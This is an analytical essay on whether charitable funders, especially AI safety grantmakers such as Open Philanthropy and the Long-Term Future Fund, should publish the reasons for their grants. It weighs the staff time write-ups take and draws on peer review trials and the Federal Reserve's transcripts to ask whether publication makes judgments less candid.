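### Who found the mistakes GiveWell admits

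GiveWell also keeps a public list of its mistakes, last updated in November 2025. In many entries, GiveWell doesn't say who noticed the problem. Where it does, it usually names staff or people already dealing with GiveWell.

While updating a review in 2011, GiveWell staff found that they had misread a document from a charity called Village Enterprise two years earlier. They had expected the charity to spend 41% of its budget on grants to small businesses, but the figure was 20%. In 2018 a spreadsheet counted one funding gap twice, which raised a recommended grant to Evidence Action's Deworm the World Initiative by $100,000. Deworm the World pointed out the error, although it was in its own favor. An Australian donor discovered that GiveWell was wrong about tax deductions in Australia.

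GiveWell found some of its most important research mistakes through red teaming, deliberately looking for weaknesses in its own recommendations. It also consulted outside specialists, two of whom thought it was too optimistic about how long mosquito nets last. Conversations with malaria experts suggested that more families were getting nets from clinics and other sources than GiveWell had assumed. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, correcting that assumption could have lowered the cost-effectiveness estimate by 15% to 30%, as much as the deworming critique did.

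In these entries, GiveWell never credits a stranger with finding a research error by reading a published analysis. This is limited evidence that readers don't catch errors, because GiveWell leaves out small research errors and the deworming critique. One entry may have begun with the contest, in which Isobel Phillips argued that better modeling of mosquitoes' resistance to insecticide could change the estimated cost of saving a life with nets by up to 20%. GiveWell later admitted that it had been averaging very erratic resistance test results without asking whether the averages made sense. The timing fits, but GiveWell doesn't say who noticed the problem.

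The list suggests that informed people find the important errors when a funder asks them to look. Publication can help them by showing exactly what the funder assumed. But a funder could get much of the same benefit by privately sending its analysis to a few experts.

### Grants to test AI agents

In AI safety, outsiders have had fewer numbers to check, and they have mostly criticized the choice of grantee or the result.

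In 2023 Open Philanthropy asked for proposals to build benchmarks, or standard tests, for AI agents. AI agents are systems that use a language model to do tasks, such as fixing software, with little human help. In the request, now on Coefficient Giving's website, Open Philanthropy explained that many experts thought agents might gain dangerous abilities within years, while almost no existing benchmark measured progress toward those abilities.

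In *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants*, forum user defun (2024) pointed out that at least two of the grants had gone to professors who were building agents. Princeton received $1,045,620 for a project under Karthik Narasimhan, who wrote on LinkedIn that he wanted to build "intelligent agents." Carnegie Mellon received $547,452 for a project under Graham Neubig, a co-founder of a company that makes an open-source coding agent. The worry was that money meant for measuring a risk would help increase it.

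Open Philanthropy had published the amounts, the purposes and the names of the two professors, so defun needed only a few searches to make the case. A list of only universities and amounts would have hidden the problem. But Max Nadeau of Open Philanthropy had already publicly addressed the general objection in a webinar for applicants, saying that testing agents sometimes meant building a capable one first, but that he expected most of the effort to go into measurement.

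His colleague Ajeya Cotra had also asked 47 experienced people in the field whether the program would do more good than harm, as she reported in *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs to study* (Cotra, 2023). She wanted to avoid what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. If ten funders can each back a risky project and nine decide it is harmful, the most optimistic one still funds it. Of the 30 people who answered, 25 were positive or leaned that way, four had no idea and one leaned negative.

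Oliver Habryka, one of the 25, thought small training runs, costing less than about $1 million, were probably fine, but that a $5 million run to train advanced models on many game environments would be bad. A reader who agreed with him would want to know how much of Princeton's money would pay for building agents. The two grant pages lacked this kind of detail. The sentence that defun quoted from each page gives only the amount, the purpose and the leader's name. One more sentence on how the money would be spent could have answered the criticism or confirmed it.

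A commenter on defun's post thought the roughly $1.5 million would be well spent if it brought ten more academics into AI safety within a year, but probably not if it brought only one. Open Philanthropy hadn't published such a target, so nobody could hold it to one. There is no sign that the criticism changed either grant.

### The video game that never appeared

In July 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund gave Lone Pine Games $100,000 to develop and market a game about the stop button problem, which is that an AI system with a goal has a reason to prevent people from switching it off. Almost two years later, Nicolae (2024), in *Review of Past Grants*, found the grant in the fund's database and searched for the game, but the database entry was the only trace of it online. The company had released one game, a city-building simulator, and had since abandoned it.

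A single line in a database was enough to find this failure, but not to judge whether the grant had been a reasonable bet. Habryka, the grant's main evaluator, gave some of the missing reasons in the replies to Nicolae. He called the grant bad in retrospect and said he probably wouldn't make it again. He said that at the time, funders had plenty of money and good projects were hard to find. He also thought that most early-stage ventures produce nothing, and that games were a promising way to explain AI safety. Another manager at the fund was skeptical that games would help. He knew of one about a paperclip-making AI that had drawn more than 450,000 players in 11 days, but he couldn't name anyone it had led into AI safety work. Habryka, though, knew several people who had learned ideas about AI safety from it.

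This useful disagreement about a type of grant took place in public only because somebody complained. If the fund had published a forecast in 2022, such as a 60% chance that the company would never release the game, readers could have told whether the loss was expected or surprising. They could also have distinguished failing to release a game from releasing an unpopular one. One commenter said that nobody can predict whether a game will be popular, but that a developer who has been paid to make one should nearly always produce something.

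Nicolae had thought donors expected an analysis like GiveWell's. Habryka begged them not to expect "any kind of rigorous analysis comparable to GiveWell's" for work on the long-term future. A colleague added that the fund's average grant was about $40,000, against more than $5 million at GiveWell, so the fund could justify far less work on each. That is a fair defense of short investigations, but it doesn't explain why the fund hadn't looked back at its results, when it could have learned about many small grants at once.

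The managers agreed that it should. One said they had commissioned some reviews of past grants but were unhappy with the results, and he thought better ones should be a priority for the second half of 2024. He also asked for Nicolae's list of other disappointing grants, to compare it with the progress reports that grantees sent the fund every six months. Nicolae had chosen this case because it involved a company rather than an individual. That was considerate, but choosing cases this way can concentrate outside criticism on the grants people feel comfortable attacking, which may not be the worst ones.

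Commenters suggested spending between 2% and 8% of a fund's money on evaluation. For the Long-Term Future Fund, 2% of its grants from 2017 on would have been about $700,000, or roughly $850 a grant. That might pay for a day or so of an evaluator's time on each, which is about enough to check whether a funded game exists.

### A review of 23 grants

Sempere (2021) had already done a more systematic review, *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*. It rated 23 grants from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, most of which Habryka and his colleagues had explained at length. Sempere searched for each grantee on Google and two forums, and left out five other grants because of possible conflicts of interest.

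| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Of the 23 grants, 11 did at least as well as expected, and the total would be 17 if all six with unknown outcomes had too. The uncertainty matters because those six received more than a third of the money. Sempere at first assumed that silence meant failure, then followed up on some grants and learned that people had done work that was unpublished or hard to find.

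The long write-ups made this review easier by recording what the managers hoped for. One grant went to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. In 2019, when his videos averaged about 20,000 views, an anonymous commenter called his work unsuccessful. The nine videos he made over the next two years averaged 107,000, so Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected. He added that whether the videos produced researchers or donors was more important and still uncertain.

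Even these write-ups rarely gave odds of success, so Sempere couldn't tell whether the managers' judgment was good. He found the overall result disappointing but thought it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk. With odds, he could have tested that. For example, if managers had given each of 20 projects a 20% chance of success, about 16 should fail. If all 20 failed, the managers were probably too optimistic, because that would happen only about 1% of the time if their odds were right.

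Sempere gave his grant-by-grant ratings to some of the fund's managers, some of whom said they were at least somewhat useful. He published only the totals and two examples, because a mistaken rating could hurt the person it described. The public therefore couldn't correct the individual ratings, which he called fairly speculative. The published part also didn't reach everyone who needed it. In the 2024 discussion of the video game, a commenter who had studied EA Funds for a criticism contest was surprised to learn that the review existed.

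### Seeing conflicts of interest

Outsiders can notice bias more easily than they can judge a technical bet, provided the funder names the people involved. Staff may honestly believe that a friendship hasn't affected them. GiveWell's list of mistakes includes an example from 2013, when Karnofsky shared a house with a colleague who was an old friend of GiveDirectly's president. GiveWell recommended GiveDirectly, and the president had stayed at the house several times. GiveWell believed this had no effect on its rankings, but disclosed it that December and created a page for such conflicts.

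Open Philanthropy's best-known disclosure concerned its March 2017 recommendation of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. On the grant page, Open Philanthropy wrote that the main benefit would come from a partnership in which Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board. It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised it and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

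People who distrust the ties between AI safety funders and AI companies have often quoted that passage, and it became more important after the Amodeis founded Anthropic, another AI company. The passage gave readers a good reason to put less weight on the staff's opinion of OpenAI. But they couldn't learn from it whether someone without those ties would have refused the grant, which Open Philanthropy had already decided to make. Open Philanthropy ended such disclosures that August.

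Cotra's 2023 survey post contains a more useful kind of disclosure because it includes what she did about her conflict of interest. She was married to Christiano, who by then ran the parent organization of ARC Evals, a group that tested AI models, so she made ARC Evals ineligible for the grants. She also named the 17 respondents who agreed to be named, including Christiano. Readers can work out that without his answer, at least 24 of the remaining 29 respondents would still be in favor, so it hardly affects the result. They can't make the same check for the 13 anonymous respondents.

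## What write-ups cost in staff time

Open Philanthropy and EA Funds both gave staff time as a reason for publishing less. Before 2016, Open Philanthropy still explained most grants in detail, and its shorter grant pages linked to *Why We Don’t Write in Detail About Every Grant*, which warned that clear writing took time and "precious staff capacity." The strength of that reason depends on the size of the grant and on how much of the work staff would do anyway.

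### The work behind one page

Suppose a funder spends ten hours on a full public rationale for Dana Ortiz's $90,000 grant. Staff take four hours to draft it, two to check it, three to agree on the wording with Ortiz and one to reply to readers. The hours are invented, but real write-ups do involve these four tasks.

A careful funder would do most of the drafting even if it published nothing, because someone has to explain to the approver why the grant is worth the money. According to Open Philanthropy's *Our Grantmaking So Far*, grant investigators fill in a standard internal template for each grant. Program officers can use a much shorter approval process for up to 10% of their grants, which probably leaves less text to reuse in a public write-up.

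Smaller funds may have few written records of their reasoning. In the comments on *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 Grant Recommendations*, one manager said they worked out estimates less often than they compared a grant with one that only just deserved funding, and that they frequently didn't spell out the comparison. To publish a rationale, that manager would have to put the reasons into words for the first time, which takes longer than editing a memo but is when writing is most likely to improve the decision.

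Only some of the checking is extra work caused by publication. Ortiz's funder would confirm her work history anyway, but it might not check every minor statement in a write-up that only colleagues were going to read.

Publication accounts for nearly all the time spent agreeing on wording, and some of that time is the grantee's. Open Philanthropy estimated that a typical investigation took 2 to 10 hours of an applicant's time, so two more hours on wording would be noticeable. Sometimes the work is wasted. Karnofsky reported that some organizations withdrew from GiveWell's process after staff had drafted a page about them, and GiveWell then published only a line saying they had declined to take part.

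Funders can limit the time this takes. GiveWell sometimes negotiated over wording for months, but in *Some Thoughts on Public Discourse*, Karnofsky (2017) said he sent drafts to the people he was writing about, told them when he expected to publish, and made clear that they had no editorial control. He thought this saved time overall because their corrections made the text more accurate.

The time spent on comments is the hardest to predict, since one post may attract no questions while another gets more than 180 comments, as Habryka's did in 2019. Karnofsky answered direct questions on Open Philanthropy's blog but often ignored side issues, and he felt no obligation to read critiques longer than five pages. Linch, the EA Funds employee, pointed out that he was replying to Grilo at length, which other funders had not done. He wondered whether his fund attracted more criticism because its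 staff said more.

### Why separate write-ups raised the cost

Open Philanthropy's work became more efficient overall when its program officers stopped writing for the public, but publishing took more staff time.

Under the old system, a program officer spends ten hours writing one document for both colleagues and the public. A memo for colleagues alone would take her six hours because she wouldn't have to explain things to strangers, so publication adds four. Under the new system, she writes only the six-hour memo. A colleague then spends five hours learning about the grant and writing the public page, and she spends one hour checking it. The total rises from ten hours to twelve, but her own time falls from ten to seven.

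That is a good tradeoff if program officers' time is scarce. But dropping the public page would now save the funder six hours instead of four, so each page looks like a worse use of time than before, even if it is just as useful to readers.

A funder can't use Open Philanthropy's experience to estimate the staff time publishing would take without knowing how it organizes the work. For a fund whose managers already write a few paragraphs to each other before voting, the extra time could be closer to four hours than to six.

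Karnofsky spent 70 hours or more on two posts about AI risk. This is the best-known figure, but it is a poor guide to how long a grant page takes to write. He was explaining why a whole field deserved funding, and many colleagues also contributed time. The posts could also be used for years. Spread over 200 grants, 70 hours comes to 21 minutes per grant, which helps explain why he preferred to write about strategy.

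### A small staff and hundreds of grants

The Long-Term Future Fund's managers wrote long explanations when they had 23 grants to cover. *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* reports that the fund made 34 grants in 2020 and 263 in the year to March 2023, and that it struggled to answer applicants quickly and reliably as the numbers grew. The fund's money was growing faster than its managers' time. In the December 2021 grant recommendations, Asya Bergal reported $4 million from two larger funders and linked the form of the write-ups to the number of grants and the managers' limited time.

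EA Funds gave the same reason when it launched its public database. It called the old payout reports excellent, but said they took up a lot of managers' time that would be better spent evaluating grants. The reports had also come out late, whereas staff could add a database entry soon after paying a grant. The Long-Term Future Fund still published occasional reports, but its 13,000-word report on 327 grants averaged only about 40 words per grant.

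Grilo compared EA Funds with Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities and publishes an in-depth report on each idea it backs. Four of Charity Entrepreneurship's 2023 reports averaged 11,700 words, and it gave new charities an average of $143,000 each. He calculated that EA Funds would need to publish about 750 words per grant to match its number of words per dollar.

Linch objected that Charity Entrepreneurship and EA Funds do different work. By his estimate, Charity Entrepreneurship produced four to eight reports a year, while the Long-Term Future Fund alone made about 200 grants. Write-ups of 750 words per grant would total about 150,000 words a year. Charity Entrepreneurship's website listed 19 people, many of them researchers. EA Funds ran all four of its funds with about two full-time employees, or the equivalent of five or six people including contractors.

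Linch was practically the only one of them with both the time and the desire to write for the public. He was publishing about one post a month, and each got 1,000 to 5,000 views. He didn't want to produce 500 to 1,000 pages a year, and asked which of his other posts he should drop to do it. Grilo replied that he would have been satisfied with a few paragraphs to a page on more of the grants, or a few reviews of past ones, and had never wanted reports as long as Charity Entrepreneurship's.

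### When a write-up is worth the time

Staff time looks cheap compared with large grants. The table shows the cost of 10 and 70 hours of staff time as a share of a typical grant, assuming an illustrative rate of $100 an hour.

| Grants | Average size | Ten hours | 70 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund | $40,000 | 2.5% | 17.5% |
| All four EA Funds | $76,000 | 1.3% | 9.2% |
| Coefficient Giving, public AI safety grants in 2025 | $1.8 million | 0.06% | 0.4% |
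| GiveWell | over $5 million | under 0.02% | under 0.14% |
| Open Philanthropy's largest grant in each of 30 areas | $14.2 million | 0.007% | 0.05% |

Spending ten hours on a write-up for each of 200 grants would take 2,000 hours, a full working year for someone who could be evaluating applications. At EA Funds, that would have been between a sixth and a fifth of the whole team's time. One of the fund's managers guessed that checking an applicant nobody knew took at least five extra hours, and often ten, for interviews and references. At that rate, the managers could have checked 200 to 400 such applicants in 2,000 hours.

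The comparison can be written as a formula. Let *G* be the size of the grant and *h* the extra hours that publication takes. Let *w* be the value of an hour of staff time in its best other use. Finally, let *b* be the benefit of publishing as a share of the grant, including better decisions, better applications and help to other donors. The write-up is worth doing when

*b* × *G* > *h* × *w*

If *b* is 1% and *w* is $100, a $40,000 grant justifies four hours of extra work, and a $14.2 million grant justifies 1,420 hours. Nobody would spend that long, since the first few hours bring most of the benefit. But staff time alone seems unlikely to justify publishing only one paragraph about a grant of that size.

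A salary may understate *w*, though. Suppose ten hours of checking an unknown applicant gives a fund a 20% chance of replacing a worthless $40,000 grant with a good one. Those hours are worth $8,000 on average, or $800 each. To be worth as much, a ten-hour write-up would have to add 20% to the value of a $40,000 grant, which few could do. For an average Coefficient Giving grant, it would have to add less than half a percent.

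The $100 an hour figure is more accurate if the funder can hire another good grantmaker or someone else to write, and the $800 figure if it can't. The Long-Term Future Fund had trouble hiring, and Linch once described most of its managers as very part-time, fitting applications around demanding jobs, so it had a strong reason to keep most entries short. Spending ten extra hours on each of Coefficient Giving's 226 public AI safety grants in 2025 would take 2,260 hours, a little more than one person's working year. At $100 an hour, it would cost about $226,000 to explain some $400 million of grants.

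The benefit of write-ups is harder to estimate than the staff time they take. There is little evidence that strangers often find decisive errors in a typical grant page, so most of the benefit probably comes from improving applications and informing other funders. If Ortiz's next potential funder can read about her referees' doubts, it might save the five to ten hours that checking a stranger takes, which would offset much of the time spent writing. But this happens only if she applies to another funder, and the time saved doesn't go to the funder that wrote the page. Funders can also get much of the same information from a phone call.

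### Green-Lowe's overhead estimate

Jason Green-Lowe argued that funders could easily afford to write and explain formal criteria. He said that Open Philanthropy was giving more than $100 million a year to AI governance, and that foundations spend an average of 11% to 15% on overhead. If Open Philanthropy spent 5% of its overhead on rubrics, it would have at least $600,000 a year for them, enough for a couple of full-time employees.

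The arithmetic is roughly right. Five percent of 11% is 0.55%, and 5% of 15% is 0.75%, which on $100 million comes to between $550,000 and $750,000. He also estimated that a smaller donor could hire an analyst for three months, for about $50,000, to write criteria and manage one round of grants. That is about $100 an hour, the rate assumed in the table.

His estimate covers designing the criteria and explaining them to applicants. It leaves out the time staff would spend scoring each application, recording why they overruled a score, and writing a public rationale for each grant. Spending ten hours on each of 200 public rationales would cost another $200,000 at $100 an hour. His budget could pay for that if the rubrics needed only one of the two employees. He also doesn't say what the funder would stop doing to free up 5% of its overhead.

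Green-Lowe accepted that a formal process wouldn't be worthwhile for a funder giving $1 million a year, which is about what the new Transformative AI Fund has to start with. By his method, that fund would have a budget of $5,500 to $7,500, or 55 to 75 hours of staff time, which might pay for a page or two of criteria and a few detailed write-ups.

He thought better criteria could also save money. If funders had told him in 2023 what they expected for $2 million, he might have turned the work down or changed his plans. Saving $2 million would cover more than three years of his proposed budget, but nobody can check now whether clear criteria would have changed his decision or the funders', and without such a change there would have been no saving.

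### Drafting with AI tools

The AI tools that Coefficient Giving's staff have begun using for write-ups could reduce the time they spend drafting, but would help less with other tasks. In the ten-hour example, if a tool saved three of the four hours of drafting but staff needed an extra hour to check its output, the total would fall to eight hours. Staff would still have to agree on the wording with Ortiz and answer readers. Over 200 grants, the tool would save 400 hours.

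The tools may help most where a funder writes separate internal and public write-ups, since they can turn the internal memo into a draft public page. Someone who knows the grant would still have to remove confidential material. The tools would help much less at a fund whose managers compare grants in their heads, because there is no memo to work from. A tool asked to write a rationale without one might supply reasons that nobody considered when the grant was made.

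AI also makes length a worse sign of effort. In his exchange with Grilo, Linch said it was easy to write thousands of uninformative words, especially with language models. He suggested judging funders by how much people know about their work and how accurate their beliefs are. A funder could apply that test without much staff time by asking a few donors why they think it made a particular grant, then comparing their answers with the grantmaker's own.

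## Whether publication makes judgments less candid

Even if AI tools made write-ups almost effortless, publishing them could make a fund's decisions worse, because people who expect strangers to read their reasons may be less frank. This worry combines four different effects, which Dana Ortiz's application can illustrate.

Ortiz's grantmaker might soften a rationale that will be published. She might believe that Ortiz gives up too quickly when an experiment fails, but write that Ortiz "would benefit from regular supervision." Public readers would then not learn of her concern, and neither would her colleagues at the fund if they vote based on the same text.

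A referee might soften what he tells the grantmaker. On a private call, Ortiz's former manager would have mentioned that she missed deadlines. Because he expects his comments to appear online, he praises her technical skill and leaves out the deadlines. A separate private memo doesn't help, since the fund never learns about the problem.

Committee members might conform to each other's views. Suppose the fund's newest manager suspects that the planted errors are too easy to find, but a senior colleague has already praised the project. If the fund will publish what each manager said, being wrong alone would be more embarrassing than being wrong with everyone else, so the new manager says nothing.

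The fund might instead turn Ortiz down and pick a well-known university lab because that grant is easier to defend, and everything in the published rationale could still be true. Karnofsky feared that staff at a hits-based funder would make this kind of choice.

Funders' own accounts show that public pages can be softer than private opinions. GiveWell, for example, was reluctant to publish anything that made a grantee highly uncomfortable. Experts also hold back for political reasons. Moore (2018) quotes the economist Dani Rodrik, who said that economists disagree openly about trade agreements in seminars but drop the caveats in public, so as not to give "ammunition to the barbarians," meaning people who don't understand the gains from trade. An AI safety grantmaker might likewise keep quiet about a weak research agenda to avoid helping people who dismiss the whole field.

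In those cases the doubts are still known privately, so the harm falls mainly on readers. The other three effects would harm the grants themselves. The closest evidence on referees and committees comes from scientific journals and a central bank.

### Reviewers who know that others will read their reports

Journals ask researchers to review papers before publication, usually anonymously, much as a fund asks referees about an applicant. The BMJ, a British medical journal, ran randomized trials to test the effects of giving reviewers less privacy.

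In the earlier trial, *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews and on reviewers' recommendations*, van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues (1999) sent each paper to two reviewers and randomly assigned each reviewer either to be named to the authors or to stay anonymous. Two editors then rated the reports without knowing which reviewers had been named. According to a summary by ASAPbio, a nonprofit that promotes openness in life science publishing, naming reviewers had no important effect on the quality of their reports, their recommendations or the time they took, but it made them significantly more likely to decline to review.

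The later trial is closer to the question of public rationales because it tested the effect of a public audience on reviewers who had already given up their anonymity. In *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers...* (Van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans, 2010), all 471 reviewers signed their reports. The BMJ told some that their reports might go on its website and sent the others' reports only to the authors. According to *Open peer review* (2011), a digest from the European Association of Science Editors, the prospect of publication had no important effect on quality, though it may have reduced the number of willing reviewers and lengthened the time they spent writing.

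Godlee (2002) observed that people who feared open review would focus on the drawbacks in such results, while those who favored it on ethical grounds would point to the lack of important adverse effects, as the BMJ did.

The trials also could not measure what reviewers left out, because editors can rate only what a reviewer wrote. A reviewer who suspected that the authors had been careless with their data could omit this and still write a report that looked thorough. The ratings exclude everyone who declined, and the people with the harshest opinions may have been the most likely to decline.

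*The effect of publishing peer review reports on referee behavior in five scholarly journals* (Bravo, Grimaldo and colleagues, 2019) examines a much larger change, though not a randomized one. Five Elsevier journals began publishing reviewers' reports alongside accepted papers, one in 2012 and the rest from late 2014. Reviewers couldn't keep a report private, but they could choose whether to sign it. The researchers analyzed 18,525 reviews of 9,220 submissions from 2010 to 2017 and checked their results against five similar journals that had not made the change.

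The share of invited reviewers who accepted fell from 43.6% to 30.9%, but it may have been falling already, and it fell at the comparison journals too. Once the researchers allowed for the trend, publication had no significant effect on willingness to review. It also didn't significantly change the time reviewers took, their recommendations as a whole, or the tone of their reports, which the researchers measured with software that scores how positive a text is.

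The exception was reviewers who were not professors and had no doctorate, who were probably younger or worked outside universities. They had been slightly harsher than professors before the change and were more generous than professors afterward. Bravo and colleagues considered the effect minor. It may also reflect a change in who took part, since this group became more willing to review. Still, the shift is what one would expect if people with less secure reputations soften their opinions the most.

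Only 8.1% of reviewers agreed to let the journals print their names, and their reports were noticeably more positive. They decided after writing their reports, so the most likely explanation is that reviewers were more willing to sign favorable ones. A fund that required its referees to be named could hear mostly from those with favorable views.

A fund that published anonymous summaries of referees' opinions could hope for the calmer result these journals got. The journals published reports only on papers they accepted, so a reviewer who wrote a damning report could expect it to stay private, as could a referee at a fund that publishes reasons only for its awards. But a grant referee judges a person, who may be a friend or a former employee, while a journal reviewer judges a paper, often by strangers. Anonymity also protects the grant referee much less. If Ortiz has had only one manager,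 the words "a former manager" identify him. So the journal studies give some reassurance about technical referees who read her pilot study, but much less about people who describe what she is like to work with.

### What happened when the Federal Reserve published its transcripts

Staff of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates in the United States, had recorded its meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes. Members believed that staff erased the tapes afterward. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that staff had kept typed transcripts. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and later those of new meetings, each after a five-year delay. Greenspan had opposed this, telling Congress that members needed to try out half-formed ideas and that publication would leave "a sterile set of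 bland pronouncements."

The news surprised most members, so researchers could compare how they spoke before and after it. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) compares the remarks of the same 19 people from 1989 to 1997, using software to sort them into 40 topics and counting statements, questions and numbers.

During the interest-rate debate, members made about 16% fewer separate statements after the change, asked 29% fewer questions and used 45% more numbers. These averages are hard to interpret because staff had begun lightly editing the transcripts, which may have removed some short interjections, and the economy was changing too. The researchers therefore compared newcomers with veterans in the same meetings, so that anything affecting everyone equally would cancel out. They expected newcomers to react more, because outsiders knew less about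 them and their reputations were still forming.

Newcomers did react more, but differently in the two main parts of a meeting. In the review of the economy, which members prepared for in advance, newcomers cited more numbers and covered a wider range of topics. Compared with a colleague who had 20 more years in the Federal Reserve, a newcomer's use of numbers rose by 48% of the earlier average. In the debate on interest rates, where Greenspan spoke first and the others responded, newcomers asked 52% fewer questions and made 34% fewer statements by the same comparison. They also kept to a narrower set of topics and were less likely to disagree with Greenspan.

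The finding about disagreement is the weakest. The estimated chance that a newcomer would go along with Greenspan rose by about three percentage points relative to a veteran's. When the researchers sorted remarks into 70 topics instead of 40, the effect was similar in size but no longer statistically significant. When they used an earlier, hand-coded record of spoken dissents, they found no significant difference. The drop in questions is larger, but it may also be because people who arrive with a prepared speech ask fewer questions.

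Hansen and colleagues then tried to work out whether the better preparation outweighed the conformity. They measured how well the topics one member raised predicted what the others talked about later. Newcomers gained influence by this measure, including over Greenspan, and the researchers concluded that preparation mattered at least as much as conformity. But the measure tracks topics rather than the quality of ideas, so a newcomer who got better at guessing what Greenspan would raise next would also score higher.

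The study is good evidence that publishing what individuals say can make junior committee members more cautious. It applies less well to a fund that publishes one explanation per grant. In the Long-Term Future Fund's 2019 report, the manager who most favored a grant usually wrote the explanation, so a colleague could object without the public reading the objection. Conformity would be a bigger risk if a fund published each manager's scores or comments, though some of it would probably exist without publication. Hansen and colleagues cite a former president of the St. Louis Fed who said that young, career-minded bank presidents with families to feed opposed the Washington governors more moderately.

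Funds would probably also gain less from extra preparation. Members of the Federal Reserve's committee had weeks to prepare for each of their eight meetings a year. Part-time managers with 200 grants to consider don't have that much time for each one, and if publication made them prepare more for some applications, they would have less time for the rest.

Economic theory also allows for the opposite distortion. In some of the models that Hansen and colleagues review, people who don't know how good their judgment is copy others, while people who are confident in it exaggerate their disagreements to look clever. A confident grantmaker with a public following might therefore choose some grants partly because they are unusual.

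### Nguyen's argument about reasons the public can follow

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen makes the most developed case that publication changes what experts choose to do in *Transparency is Surveillance* (2021). He points out that experts often act on reasons outsiders can't assess. Some take years of training to follow, and others are hard to put into words, such as an experienced pediatrician's sense that a baby is seriously ill. If the public demands a justification it can understand, the expert has to find one, and it may not be the reason that persuaded her.

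An expert's response to having to justify her actions publicly depends on how closely outsiders can check. If the checks are loose, she can act as she would have anyway and invent a reason for the public. Nguyen takes this possibility from the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who complained in 2002 that people who expect publication write bland, uninformative references. If the checks are tighter, the expert takes only actions she can also justify publicly. In the most damaging case, she makes the public justification itself her goal.

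Ortiz's grantmaker could go through all three stages. At first, she likes how Ortiz reasons about failed experiments, but on the public page she cites Ortiz's "relevant software experience" instead. Later, after readers question a few such grants, she considers only applicants who have published papers and uses her own judgment to choose among them. Eventually she funds whoever has published the most.

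Nguyen draws his evidence from history and sociology. Members of Congress accused the National Endowment for the Arts of mishandling funds because plays it supported did badly at the box office. Its staff could have answered that the plays were daring or original, but Congress had no way to tell a sincere artistic judgment from favoritism. The US Army Corps of Engineers weighed many kinds of considerations for over a century. It relied on cost-benefit analysis only after members of Congress repeatedly accused it of favoring particular places. When a magazine began ranking American law schools, administrators at first balanced the rankings against other things they valued. Within a decade, most seem to have made the rankings their main goal.

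He does not conclude that experts should work in secret, because scrutiny exposes corruption and bias even though it also restricts skill. He thinks people have to decide in each case how much skill they are willing to lose, and that scrutiny is most worthwhile when the experts are likely to be biased and the people watching them are careful and well-meaning.

### Grants that rest on judgments of people

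AI safety grantmaking relies heavily on reasons of this kind. Researchers speak of "research taste," a sense of which questions are worth pursuing and which results to distrust. A grantmaker with good taste might see promise in Ortiz's pilot study but be unable to demonstrate it to a donor. Later results won't show outsiders whether the grantmaker was right, either. Nguyen uses the term "litmus test" for a success that non-experts can recognize, such as a bridge that stays up. Research meant to prevent a disaster has no such test, because the disaster might never have happened anyway.

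But his examples differ from a grant rationale. Congress could punish the arts agency and judged it by a number it could look up. Readers of a grant page can't cut off Coefficient Giving's money, and a written explanation doesn't need a number and can include reasons that nobody can verify. Habryka told donors that he backed a PhD student because of how the student worked, even though he doubted the research would lead anywhere. Donors couldn't confirm his impression, but he didn't have to replace it with something they could confirm.

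Public funds face more pressure because their donors can stop giving. But many of the people who read their rationales closely are specialists, and Nguyen expects less distortion when experts explain themselves to other experts. Anyone can read a rationale published online, though, and after a stranger mocks one of her grants, a grantmaker may write the next rationale, or choose the next grant, with that stranger in mind.

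The difficulty of explaining taste also makes favoritism hard to detect. Nguyen acknowledges that outsiders can't easily distinguish an arts administrator who sees promise in an unknown artist from one who gives money to art school friends. The same is true in a small field where grantmakers often rely on referrals from people they trust. So publication is most likely to distort the grants that most need review by someone else.

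There is a little evidence on whether AI safety funders avoid grants that are hard to defend. The managers who wrote the 2019 report expected to publish their reasons and still made unconventional grants, paying for copies of a fan-fiction novel and supporting a former workshop instructor recovering from burnout. But they had volunteered to write at length, and Habryka was unusually willing to put up with criticism. Nobody outside the fund knows which odd applications, if any, the managers turned down because they didn't want to explain them.

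A fund could test whether publishing its reasons makes it less likely to choose applicants without a university post or a well-known referee. Before anyone read the applications, it would randomly mark half of them as ones whose reasons it would publish if it funded them, then compare these applicants' share of the awards in each half. With 100 awards in each half, a fall in that share from 50% to 30% would usually be clear, but a fall to 40% could easily be chance. The fund could also count the doubts in managers' private notes on each half to learn whether publication had made them less frank with each other.

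### Whether writing for critics improves judgment

Supporters of publication can reply that a private opinion isn't necessarily honest or careful. Trish Groves, who joined the BMJ in 1989, recalled that she often had to cut out the useful parts of an anonymous review and paste them onto another sheet, because the original was too rude or destructive to send to the author. Numerous studies at the time were also finding that reviewers were biased against certain authors, institutions and nationalities. Karim Khan, who argued the other side in the same debate, worried that signing reviews keeps reviewers from being completely frank. Both could be right, since a grantmaker who has to explain herself may drop an unfair remark about Ortiz's lack of a degree and also a fair one about her deadlines.

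Some evidence suggests that reviewers who sign their reports write better ones. *Retrospective analysis of the quality of reports by author-suggested and non-author-suggested reviewers* describes a study at the British Journal of Psychiatry in which 245 of 322 reviewers agreed to sign, and signed reports scored 5.5% higher for quality than unsigned ones. *The academic impact of Open Science*, a review of research on openness, describes the effects of open peer review on quality as generally neutral to positive. These gains are small, and the BMJ trials didn't find any. But if openness made reviewers much less useful, at least some of these studies would probably show a clear decline in quality.

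The Federal Reserve study is the strongest support for the reply, because newcomers arrived better prepared. Nguyen's argument suggests a less favorable reading, that members may have cited more numbers to look rigorous because outsiders find numbers the easiest reasons to accept. The influence measure counts somewhat against this reading, since the colleagues who took up the newcomers' topics were experts themselves. But experts can also get used to talking about whatever is easiest to defend.

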